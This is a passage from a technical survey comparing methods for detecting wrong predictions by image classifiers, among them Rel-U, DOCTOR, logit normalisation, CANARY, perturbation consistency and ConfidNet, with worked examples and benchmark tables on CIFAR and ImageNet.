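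so that S becomes small on correct predictions and large on wrong ones. The constant λ, between zero and one, balances the two groups. The weights must be symmetric and non-negative, and the weight of a label paired with itself must be zero, so a prediction with all its probability on one label has no uncertainty. The sum of the squared weights must also stay below a fixed limit, since otherwise larger and larger weights could lower the objective without end.

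No iterative training is necessary. The objective is a weighted sum of the dᵢⱼ, so the best weight for each pair follows directly from the average product of its two probabilities:

dᵢⱼ = (1/Z) · max(0, λ · mean of pᵢpⱼ on wrong predictions − (1 − λ) · mean of pᵢpⱼ on correct predictions)

for i ≠ j, where Z only sets the overall scale. Suppose the average product for cat and dog is 0.08 on wrong predictions and 0.01 on correct ones. With λ = 0.5 and Z = 1, the weight is 0.035. For cat and truck, the averages might be 0.001 and 0.002, which gives a negative number and therefore a weight of zero. A prediction split 60–40 between cat and dog then has an uncertainty of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.035, or about 0.017, while the same split between cat and truck has none. The weights that Dadalto and colleagues learned on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. Most of the misclassified dogs were labelled as cats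 and vice versa, and the cat–dog pair received a high weight.

One weakness of Rel-U is that it can assign zero uncertainty to a nearly even split between cat and truck if such splits were rare among the wrong predictions in the held-out data, even though such a strange output probably deserves suspicion. How well Rel-U estimates its weights depends on the number of errors available. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set is 1,000 images, and a classifier with 95.4% accuracy gets about 46 of them wrong, while there are 45 pairs of labels to weight. With 100 labels there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 labels there are 499,500, although each error informs several pairs at once through its softmax probabilities. Dadalto and colleagues say the method needs hundreds or a few thousand examples, compared with hundreds of thousands for methods that retrain the classifier. They found that more data generally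 helped, especially on CIFAR-100.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning

Dadalto and colleagues compared the detectors on 20 combinations of two architectures, two data sets and five training methods. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correct predictions and measured the percentage of wrong predictions that were also accepted. For ODIN, DOCTOR and Rel-U, they chose the temperature and the size of the gradient step on held-out data. Rel-U had the lowest percentage in 11 combinations and tied with DOCTOR for the lowest in three. ODIN had the lowest in all four combinations where training normalised the logits, and DOCTOR had the lowest in the other two.

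The table covers the classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Its last two columns come from a separate test on the same architectures and data sets, with no gradient step, T = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Network and data set | MSP | ODIN | DOCTOR | Rel-U | DOCTOR, untuned | Rel-U, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
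| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 24.3 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

Without tuning, DOCTOR is slightly ahead of Rel-U in every row, and neither differs much from the MSP. Most of their apparent advantage over the MSP therefore depends on tuning, which the plain MSP didn't receive. ODIN is the fairer baseline because it is the MSP with the same two adjustments, and the gains over it are smaller. The temperature may matter more than the gradients, because in a separate analysis of Rel-U's settings, Dadalto and colleagues found that a gradient step of zero was usually close to the best choice. They also found similar AUROCs for all the methods, so any advantage Rel-U has is concentrated at thresholds that accept nearly all correct predictions.

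Rel-U did better on corrupted images, where it let through fewer errors than DOCTOR and had a similar or higher AUROC. The researchers fitted it on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 19 kinds of severe distortion, such as blur and noise, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average.

One ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet was very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.41. Without tuning, DOCTOR missed 76.0% of the errors and Rel-U missed 51.7%. The researchers then chose a temperature only to calibrate the probabilities, and the figures became 55.4% for DOCTOR and 53.0% for Rel-U. Adjusting this single constant closed most of the gap between DOCTOR and Rel-U, which uses a matrix with nearly half a million different weights.

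### Normalising the logits

If one constant can repair that much, the fault in some ImageNet classifiers must have a fairly simple form. Cattelan and Silva looked for it in 84 classifiers from public repositories. They tried six scores on each: the MSP, the two margins, entropy, the sum of squared probabilities from DOCTOR, and the largest logit. They computed each score from the plain logits and, where it made a difference, after temperature scaling and after a normalisation of their own, which has three steps:

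1. Subtract the mean of the K logits from each logit, and call the results v₁ to v_K.
2. Divide each result by the size of the whole vector, (|v₁|ᵐ + … + |v_K|ᵐ)^(1/m), for some exponent m.
3. Use the largest of the normalised values as the confidence score.

The third step does not use softmax. The method also works when only the probabilities are available, if they are precise enough, because their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant that the first step removes.

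To compare classifiers of different accuracy, the researchers divided the E-AURC by its value for a random ranking. The resulting normalised AURC is zero for a perfect ranking and one for a random one. The ten predictions ranked in the first section would score 0.44. The researchers chose the temperature or exponent that gave the lowest AURC on 5,000 ImageNet images, then evaluated the scores on another 45,000.

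The next table compares two of the classifiers, and lower values in it are better. EfficientNet-V2-XL labels 85.6% of the images correctly but had the lowest AUROC in the survey by Galil and colleagues. VGG16, an older network, labels 71.6% correctly.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL, plain | EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalised | VGG16, plain | VGG16, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
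| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.169 | 0.338 | 0.202 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.172 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Sum of squares | 0.449 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.184 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate than VGG16, but before the repair it was much worse at ranking its own errors. After the repair, all six scores reach about the same level, slightly better than VGG16's. The AUROC of EfficientNet-V2-XL rises from 0.773 with the MSP to 0.874 with the normalised largest logit. The labels do not change, so the classifier's outputs already contained the information needed for the better ranking.

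None of the methods noticeably raised the AUROC of ViT-L/16-384, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy, above the 0.885 it had with the plain MSP. ViT-L/16, a less accurate network of the same basic design, improved from 0.859 to 0.877, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether normalisation helps. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved. When each classifier used the better of the MSP and the normalised score, its accuracy almost completely determined its rank by AURC.

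Neither plain entropy nor the plain version of DOCTOR's sum of squares beat the MSP by more than 0.01 in normalised AURC on any of the 84 classifiers. The plain logit margin improved on the MSP by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.058 for the MSP with a tuned temperature and 0.069 for the normalised largest logit. These averages count a loss as zero, on the assumption that an engineer would notice it and go back to the MSP. They therefore leave out losses such as the one on VGG16, where the logit margin ranks predictions worse than the MSP does.

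### Too little confidence, not too much

Cattelan and Silva found that classifiers with many very confident predictions tended to rank them well, while those that ranked them poorly were underconfident. This ruled out their expectation that normalisation helps by reducing overconfidence. A network can be underconfident because it assigns a little probability to each of hundreds of labels that have no real chance of being correct. Together, these labels can take up a large share of the total probability.

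An example with 102 classes shows how this distorts the ranking. For input A, the logits are 5, 1 and a hundred values of −0.06. For input B, they are 10, 9 and a hundred values of −0.19. A's top label is far ahead of every other label, but the hundred small logits take up 38% of the probability and reduce the MSP to 0.60. B has a close runner-up but a higher MSP, 0.73. Normalising with m = 5 reverses the order, giving almost exactly 1 for A and 0.91 for B, because raising small ratios to the fifth power makes them negligible. A temperature of 0.5 also ranks A first, with 0.996 for A and 0.88 for B.

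Cattelan and Silva measured this effect in a real classifier, EfficientNet-B3. In the ordinary softmax, the labels ranked 100th or lower together carried about twice as much weight as the runner-up. With a tuned temperature they carried 0.5% as much, and with normalisation 2.4%. A very low temperature suppresses serious competitors as well as irrelevant labels. As the temperature approaches zero, the score ranks inputs by the logit margin alone. Normalisation removes the near-zero logits but keeps more of the influence of the large ones, which may explain its small advantage.

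The likely causes include label smoothing and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Cattelan and Silva suspected both but did not test them.

The best temperature for calibration differed from the best one for ranking. The best temperature for calibration reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.13 to 0.03, but its gain in normalised AURC was only 0.037. The temperature chosen for ranking had a gain of 0.058 and a calibration error of 0.10. An engineer who needs both can rank the predictions with the normalised score and then recalibrate that score with an increasing function.

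### Data needs and performance on new data

Normalisation needs few labelled examples because it has only one setting to tune. Fewer than 500 images were enough for nearly the best result on ImageNet, which is less than one image for every two classes, and fewer than 100 were enough on CIFAR-100. With 500 images, the average gain of the normalised largest logit fell only from 0.069 to 0.067, while that of the MSP with a tuned temperature fell from 0.058 to 0.052. Tuning adds little, since fixing m at 5 or 6 for every classifier gave an average gain of 0.068. An engineer would still want some labelled data to check whether the plain MSP is better for their classifier.

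The gains also carried over to images unlike those used for tuning. Cattelan and Silva took a ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and measured how many of its predictions on harder images they could accept while keeping that accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by the original procedure, accuracy at full coverage was 69.8%. Selecting predictions by MSP restored 80.8% accuracy at 76.2% coverage, and selecting them by the normalised score restored it at 78.7%. On moderately corrupted images, where accuracy at full coverage was 58.9%, the corresponding coverages were 52.3% and 58.6%. The ranking of predictions got worse on the harder images, but by about as much as the drop in accuracy would predict.

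## Scores that use internal features or repeated runs

A score computed only from the logits can't separate a wrong prediction from a correct one with the same logits. To do that, a detector needs other information, such as the features behind the logits or the classifier's outputs for slightly altered copies of the input.

### What the MSP discards

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, describes each photograph with 768 features. Its last layer turns them into 1,000 logits, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reduces the logits to one number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes geometrically how this loses information. Around any given input, the MSP is sensitive to small changes in the features along only one direction of the 768-dimensional space, and small steps in the 767 perpendicular directions leave it almost unchanged. The sensitive direction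 differs from input to input, so this holds only locally.

When a network has fewer logits than features, the logits lose information too. If it computes ten logits from 512 features, the features can change by any amount in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. ViT-B/16 has more logits than features, so its logits can in principle preserve all the information in the features, and the loss comes from reducing the logits to the MSP.

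Much of the discarded variation may be unrelated to errors. Distance from the training data is a plausible exception, because softmax scores don't measure how typical an input is. Two photographs can get the same logits, and so the same label "cat", even though one has features close to those of the training cats and the other has features far from any training example, which leaves its label with less support.

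### Trust Score and SIRC

Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares an input's distance in feature space to the region where training examples of the predicted class are dense with its distance to the nearest other class. If the classifier predicts "cat" for an input that lies 2 units from the cats and 6 from the dogs, the label is probably right, but if those distances were swapped, it would probably be wrong.

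SIRC, a method by Xia and Bouganis, combines the softmax score with a feature statistic that does not depend on the predicted class. One version uses the sum of the absolute feature values. Another uses the size of the residual, the part of the feature vector left after removing the directions in which features vary most.

Shin and Kim tested both methods on five ImageNet classifiers, each under 77 shifted test settings: 15 kinds of image corruption at five severities, photographs that are especially hard for classifiers (ImageNet-A), and drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). By E-AURC, Trust Score matched or beat the MSP in 130 of the 385 classifier-setting pairs, and the residual version of SIRC did so in 289. At worst, Trust Score's AUROC was 0.133 below the MSP's, and SIRC's was 0.039 below.

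Several distance scores designed to find unfamiliar inputs did much worse. On ViT-B/16, a nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.494, about chance, while the MSP reached 0.854. Distance alone is therefore a poor replacement for confidence, but it may be a useful addition.

### How CANARY combines distance with confidence

Shin and Kim built a detector called CANARY to supply only what the MSP lacks. It needs no further training and works in four steps:

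1. Take the features of the training images that the classifier labels correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Subtract the mean and these directions from every feature vector. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. Measure the distance from a new input's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correct training images of the predicted class.
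3. Convert this distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. Convert the MSP into a percentile s_m in the same way, so that low values of either number are unusual for a correct prediction.
4. Combine the two percentiles into a confidence score, S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

The weight w is the only number tuned for each classifier. Shin and Kim choose the value that gives the highest AUROC on ordinary validation images and keep it for all shifted data.

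Suppose input A has s_m = 0.30 and s_r = 0.02, so its confidence is slightly low and its features are very unusual. Input B has s_m = 0.25 and s_r = 0.50. With w = 0.95, A scores −1.34 and B scores −1.35, so A ranks just above B, as it does with the MSP alone. With w = 0.70, A scores −2.02 and B scores −1.18, so B ranks well above A.

### Which of the steps matter

Shin and Kim arrived at this design through a factorial experiment that independently varied how to define the residual, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an input with all training images or only those of the predicted class. With the ViT-B/16 residual alone, comparing only within the predicted class had the largest effect, raising the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The definition of the residual changed the AUROC by 2.1 points and the distance measure by 1.5.

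When they combined the residual score with the MSP, the 5.6-point advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. They attribute this to the MSP already reflecting how clearly an input belongs to one class. They kept the comparison within the predicted class because it still helped on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A for every network. Comparing with all training images helped less there and made results worse on ViT-B/16.

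Nearest neighbours have the advantage of not assuming a particular distribution for the data. The residuals of ViT-B/16 are close to normally distributed within each class, and fitting a normal distribution to each class worked as well as nearest neighbours (AUROC 0.748 and 0.747). Extreme residuals are much more common in Swin-B, another vision transformer, and nearest neighbours did better on that model (0.760 against 0.740).

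The first step, removing the main directions of variation, matters less than the theory behind it suggests. Shin and Kim argue that a feature score adds to the MSP only if it excludes these directions, but in their robustness test, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 whether they removed none of them or 90%. They reply that combining the score with the MSP absorbs the redundant information anyway. If so, removing directions mainly saves memory, and the results don't show that the useful information lies only in the residual.

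### Reliable gains, mostly small

CANARY matched or improved on the MSP in 382 of the 385 shifted settings measured by E-AURC and in 379 measured by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002, which is within the variation between random seeds. The table gives averages over the 77 shifted settings for each network.

| Network | MSP's AUROC on ordinary images | Weight w on the MSP | MSP, shifted images | SIRC (residual), shifted images | CANARY, shifted images |
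|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 |

The gain grows as the MSP gets worse. On ViT-B/16 it is 0.0008, so CANARY correctly orders about eight more of every 10,000 random pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. On EfficientNet-B4 the gain is eleven times as large, and on ImageNet-R alone that network's AUROC rises from 0.813 to 0.841. Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the final stage of training. The version with the better MSP gained 0.08 percentage points, and the other gained 0.42.

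A method that needs less computation might have achieved some of CANARY's larger gains. Cattelan and Silva's normalised logits greatly improved the ranking of another EfficientNet, but CANARY's 19 baselines did not include them. Part of the improvement on EfficientNet-B4 may therefore be obtainable from its logits alone.

Other detectors can also outperform CANARY when the type of shift is known. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, which uses distance to the decision boundary, had a higher AUROC than CANARY on all five networks, by 0.007 to 0.027. But in other settings its AUROC was as much as 0.066 below the MSP's. CANARY's main strength is that it rarely does worse than the MSP. CANARY can't detect an error when the input's features are typical of the wrong class.

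The extra computation takes only about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card. For ViT-B/16, the stored training residuals take up about 0.6 GB.

### A case where distance made detection worse

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested a simpler combination on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. The distance score scales each of the 512 features by its standard deviation and measures how far an input lies from the average of the predicted class. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 held-out images, combined this distance with the MSP and entropy.

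| Score | AUROC | Errors in the top 5,000 predictions | Errors in the top 8,000 | Errors in the top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding distance quadrupled the errors among the most trusted half of the predictions but made almost no difference at 90% coverage. It also made a low error rate harder to guarantee. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, a threshold on entropy could accept 84.8% of the test images, compared with 80.6% for the three-part score, while keeping the error rate among accepted predictions below 5% with statistical confidence. With only 250 calibration images, the three-part score could not meet this target, while entropy still allowed 70.8% coverage.

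The 0.042 loss in AUROC is too large to be due to the chance selection of test images, because resampling them gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049. However, Gogulapati trained only one classifier, so another training run could give a different result.

### Why the two results differ

Differences between the experiments explain part of the conflict. The MSP of ShiftGuard's classifier has an AUROC of 0.923, higher than that of any network in the CANARY experiments, and Gogulapati tested the classifier only on ordinary images. Given the trend in the CANARY experiments, adding distance should have improved the result by almost nothing. This explains why distance didn't help, but not why it made the result worse.

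The loss more likely came from how the scores were combined. Gogulapati suggests, but has not tested, that the logistic regression let noise in the distance reorder the confident predictions. On the images used to fit the regression, the MSP averaged 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074. A drop from 0.999 to 0.95 is therefore about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which an ordinary difference in distance can outweigh. The error counts fit this explanation, since the loss was greatest among the most confident predictions. CANARY uses percentiles, which spread out these closely spaced MSP values.

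The fitted coefficients are consistent with this. With each input scaled to a standard deviation of one, they were 0.77 for the MSP, 1.56 for entropy and 0.59 for distance. Entropy rises when the MSP falls, so the first two partly cancel, leaving a net weight of about 0.8 on confidence if they change by equal amounts. By this rough estimate, distance had more than 40% of the total weight, whereas CANARY gives it between 5% and 30%. CANARY's weight is also chosen to maximise AUROC, while logistic regression fits error probabilities, and ShiftGuard's three-part score was slightly better calibrated than the version without distance.

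Shin and Kim provide indirect evidence that the formula can cause a loss this large. They combined the MSP with another feature signal, the reconstruction error of a non-linear version of their first step, in two ways. Simply multiplying the two lowered the AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points. With CANARY's weighted formula, the largest loss was 2.7 points, and two of the eight combinations improved slightly.

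The distance scores also differ in quality. ShiftGuard represents each class by the average of about 93 images, while CANARY searches for neighbours among all correctly classified training examples. The type of network is a less likely cause, because with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat the MSP in all 75 corrupted settings.

These explanations are inferences from the two designs, since neither study tested them directly. Putting ShiftGuard's distance into CANARY's formula, with the same classifier and images, would show how much of the loss comes from the combination.

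### Running the classifier on altered copies

A detector can also measure how the classifier's output changes when the input changes slightly. A small change in contrast should not alter a correct label, but it may alter one based on an accidental detail.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, ran a classifier on each image and on five altered copies: one flipped horizontally, one blurred, one in greyscale, one with more contrast and one with adjusted brightness. They put each version's logits in the order the classifier ranked the labels for the original image, kept the first few, and trained a small network on held-out data to predict the classifier's errors from these logits.

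On STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.806. The small network reached 0.814 with the original image's logits alone and 0.846 with the logits from all six versions. On ImageNet, adding the altered copies raised the network's AUROC from 0.866 to 0.875. Measuring only how much a single alteration changed the output gave an AUROC between 0.708 and 0.809 on STL-10, at best about level with the MSP.

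These results show that several versions of an image contain more information than one, but they don't show that the useful information is the disagreement between them. The small network could have learned to average the six outputs instead.

### When consistency adds information

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied the disagreement itself. They applied six mild alterations to each image: a two-degree rotation, small changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of copies that keep the original label and one minus the mean change in the MSP. If five of six copies keep the label and the MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

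They first derived what has to happen for a label to change. Let γ be the logit margin of the original image, and let Δ be the vector of changes in the logits. The label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. With logits of 5, 2 and 0, the margin is 3, so the change must have a length of at least 2.12. The smallest sufficient change lowers the first logit by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5.

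The original output already contains γ, so consistency can add information only through Δ. Kalita and Singh prove that if Δ is independent of whether the label is correct, given the original logits, then no score that adds consistency can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score from those logits. Consistency can therefore improve on that best score only if correct and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to respond differently to the alterations. Extra runs can still improve on the MSP, because the MSP may not be the best possible score from the logits.

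To check the condition, they grouped images with similar margins and tested whether the size of Δ separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Over 84 runs, the average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. This supports the condition but doesn't prove it, because the test holds only the margin fixed, not all the logits, and doesn't use the direction of Δ.

The consistency score also did worse than the MSP at detecting errors on ordinary images. For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the MSP. For networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, it was 0.904, compared with 0.920. Computing the consistency score requires seven runs per image, which in practice took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run.

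Averaging worked better than measuring disagreement. Kalita and Singh averaged the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks' predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image, and the confidence of this average reached an AUROC of 0.939. In a separate comparison of 13 models, averaging only matched the MSP. Averaging may therefore explain part of the improvement that Bahat and Shakhnarovich found, although their alterations were also stronger and their STL-10 classifier was right only 72% of the time.

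The inequality can be used without extra runs on new images. Kalita and Singh calculate √2 times the largest ‖Δ‖ for each of 1,000 unlabelled images and set a threshold above about 95% of these values. If new images come from the same source, the chance that one has a margin above the threshold and still changes label under the six alterations is at most 5%. This guarantee does not limit how often the classifier's labels are wrong. On average, 23% of images had margins above the threshold, and the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

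### Noise, attacks and stable mistakes

Consistency helped when something had distorted the original confidence. On images with added noise, where the classifiers were far too confident, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring was the most useful alteration because it removes some of the noise, so if blurring changes the label, the noise probably caused the original one. A score based on blurring alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

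This advantage is hard to use without knowing the type of shift in advance. Adding consistency to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on all the other families of corruption.

They also tested images that an attacker had changed slightly to cause errors. At the smallest attack strength, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The MSP reached only 0.37, because the attack made the classifier assign high confidence to the wrong labels. An attacker who also optimised for stable labels could evade the check, but at twice the smallest strength only 6% of such attacks still changed the label.

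Consistency across altered copies of an image doesn't reveal a mistake that the classifier makes on every copy. Kalita and Singh retrained the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10 after removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet it gave 82% of their altered copies the same label it had given the originals.

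## Training a separate detector on a frozen classifier

Most of the scores described so far use a fixed formula with a few constants to tune. An engineer can instead train a second model on many of the classifier's predictions to tell the correct ones from the wrong ones.

### The recipe

The procedure is much the same for all such detectors:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
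2. Run it on labelled examples and mark each prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Choose what the detector reads: the classifier's probabilities, its logits, its features or some mixture.
4. Train the detector to predict the mark, or a related number, from these inputs.
5. For a new input, take the label from the classifier and only the confidence score from the detector.

The classifier's accuracy stays exactly as it was, which methods that train one network to produce labels and confidence together can't promise.

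*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) describes a system that uses a detector to correct the labels it flags. On its three data sets, between 49% and 66% of the flagged predictions were wrong, a higher share than with flagging by the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The rest were false alarms. A false alarm wastes some time if a person reviews the flagged cases, but software that replaces the label automatically can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

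The choice in step 3 determines how many weights the detector has to learn. For a classifier with 512 features and ten labels, a linear detector has 11 weights if it reads the logits and 513 if it reads the features. Some detectors read several layers. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) trains a small linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer to predict the label, then trains another model to predict from all the probes' outputs whether the network is right. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reads several layers of a ResNet-50 and has 1.3 million weights, about 5% as many as the network.

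### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) introduced ConfidNet, the best-known detector of this kind, in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. It uses a different training target, the true class probability (TCP), which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The MSP is 0.6 whatever the animal is, but if the animal is a dog, the TCP is 0.3. The TCP equals the MSP when the prediction is correct and can't be larger than the MSP when it is wrong.

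Two facts make the TCP attractive as a measure of confidence:

- If it is above 1/2, the label is correct. All the other probabilities together come to less than 1/2, so none of them can be the largest.
- If it is below 1/K, the label is wrong. The K probabilities add up to one and so average 1/K, which means that some other label must have more than 1/K.

Between these limits, the classifier may be right or wrong. If it assigns three labels probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the first label is true, the TCP is 0.40 and the classifier is right. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and the second label is true, the TCP is also 0.40, but the classifier is wrong. This uncertain range disappears with two labels and runs from 0.001 to 0.5 with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found that the TCPs of correct and wrong predictions overlapped very little, possibly because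 overconfident networks seldom produce middling probabilities.

The true class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet has to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. The guarantees don't apply to this estimate, so a ConfidNet score of 0.6 does not prove that the predicted label is correct.

Even a perfect estimate of the TCP would not always rank inputs by how likely the classifier is to be right. ConfidNet minimizes the squared difference between its score and the TCP, so its best possible score for a given kind of input is the average TCP. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs 0.95 and 0.05 for one kind of input and is right 80% of the time. The average TCP is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. For another kind, it outputs 0.6 and 0.4 and is right 90% of the time, so the average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The second kind gets a lower score even though the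 classifier is right about it more often. If a detector were trained only on whether each prediction was right, its best possible scores would be 0.8 and 0.9.

The TCP target nevertheless did better in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, it gave an AUPR of 0.499, compared with 0.480 for right-or-wrong marks. The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the cases to find. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that the detector flags. A random score has an AUPR roughly equal to the error rate. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the TCP helps because it carries more detail. Correct predictions made with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same right-or-wrong mark but different TCP values, so the detector can learn about difficulty even from correct predictions. This matters when there are few errors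 to learn from.

They also tried dividing the TCP by the MSP. This ratio is always one for a correct prediction. In the two-label example it would average 0.81 and 0.97, which is the right order. The ratio did slightly worse than the TCP on CIFAR-10 (0.488) and slightly better on a street-scene data set where each pixel is an example (0.514 against 0.505).

### Two stages and a second encoder

ConfidNet consists of five fully connected layers that read the features just before the classifier's last layer. A final sigmoid keeps its confidence score between zero and one. Training has two stages.

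In the first, the whole classifier stays frozen and training updates only the five new layers. The detector adds little computation because it shares the classifier's encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features.

In the second stage, ConfidNet also trains a copy of the classifier's encoder, because the features that are best for classifying an object may not be best for detecting a mistake. The original encoder stays fixed because the classifier's last layer is fitted to its features, and changing them would change the logits and some of the predicted labels. It would also change the training target, since the TCP is computed from the classifier's output. Corbière and colleagues lower the learning rate at this stage and switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, so that the copy stays close to the original.

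With the copy, every new image must pass through two encoders. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), an extended account of the work, acknowledges that this doubles the computation but reports that ConfidNet still detects errors better than an ensemble of two classifiers.

The 2020 results are averages over five runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits. The last column shows results for ConfidNet trained on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the classifier's own training images.

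| Data set and classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, MSP | AUPR, ConfidNet | AUPR, ConfidNet on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.9728 | 0.9789 | 0.473 | 0.597 | 0.382 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.9849 | 0.9872 | 0.361 | 0.455 | 0.319 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 0.9293 | 0.9315 | 0.462 | 0.486 | 0.432 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.9118 | 0.9205 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.530 |
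| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.8585 | 0.8717 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.738 |

ConfidNet trained on the classifier's training images beat the MSP in every row, though by at most 0.013 AUROC. On CIFAR-100, averaging many runs with dropout left on did slightly better than ConfidNet, with an E-AURC of 0.0465 against 0.0472 (lower is better).

Much of the gain depends on the second encoder. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the same AUPR as the MSP after the first stage, 0.713, and reached 0.736 only after the second stage. The 2019 paper had reported a small gain from the first stage alone, 0.727 against 0.720 for the MSP.

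### Small networks that read the logits

A detector that reads only logits takes little compute to run and needs no access to the classifier's inner layers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) presents one called Introspection-Net. It has three layers of 128 units and learns to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

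A detector that reads the classifier's logits can use their overall level, which softmax discards. Logits of 12, 7 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 7, 2 and −3, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The overall level was informative in Aigrain and Detyniecki's digit classifier, where the largest logit averaged 16.5 on ordinary digits but only 3.4 on digits altered by an attack called DeepFool.

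The digit classifier was 99.65% accurate, so it made 35 errors on the 10,000 test images. To get more errors, the researchers pasted black squares over digits until the classifier failed. They trained the detector on 5,000 ordinary images and 700 from each of eight other groups: the misclassified digits with black squares, three kinds of attack, two kinds of random noise, and two other image datasets. They did the same for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

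Introspection-Net was very good at recognising the foreign and attacked images. On one attack against the CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC was 0.98, while the MSP's was only 0.14 because the attack produced wrong labels with high confidence. On manufactured errors, its advantage was small: 0.878 against 0.863 for digits and 0.698 against 0.676 for CIFAR-10. The tests used the same kinds of attack and foreign image as the training, so they don't measure how well the detector detects new kinds.

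*ESupNNet* (2026) uses a logit-based detector to catch errors caused by hardware faults that corrupt the classifier's stored weights. It reports an AUROC above 0.96 on five combinations of network and data set, with at most 1% more computation. These errors may be much easier to detect from the logits than an uncorrupted network's ordinary errors, such as mistaking a dog for a cat, so the result is only weak evidence that the detector would work well on ordinary errors.

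### RED: correcting the MSP instead of replacing it

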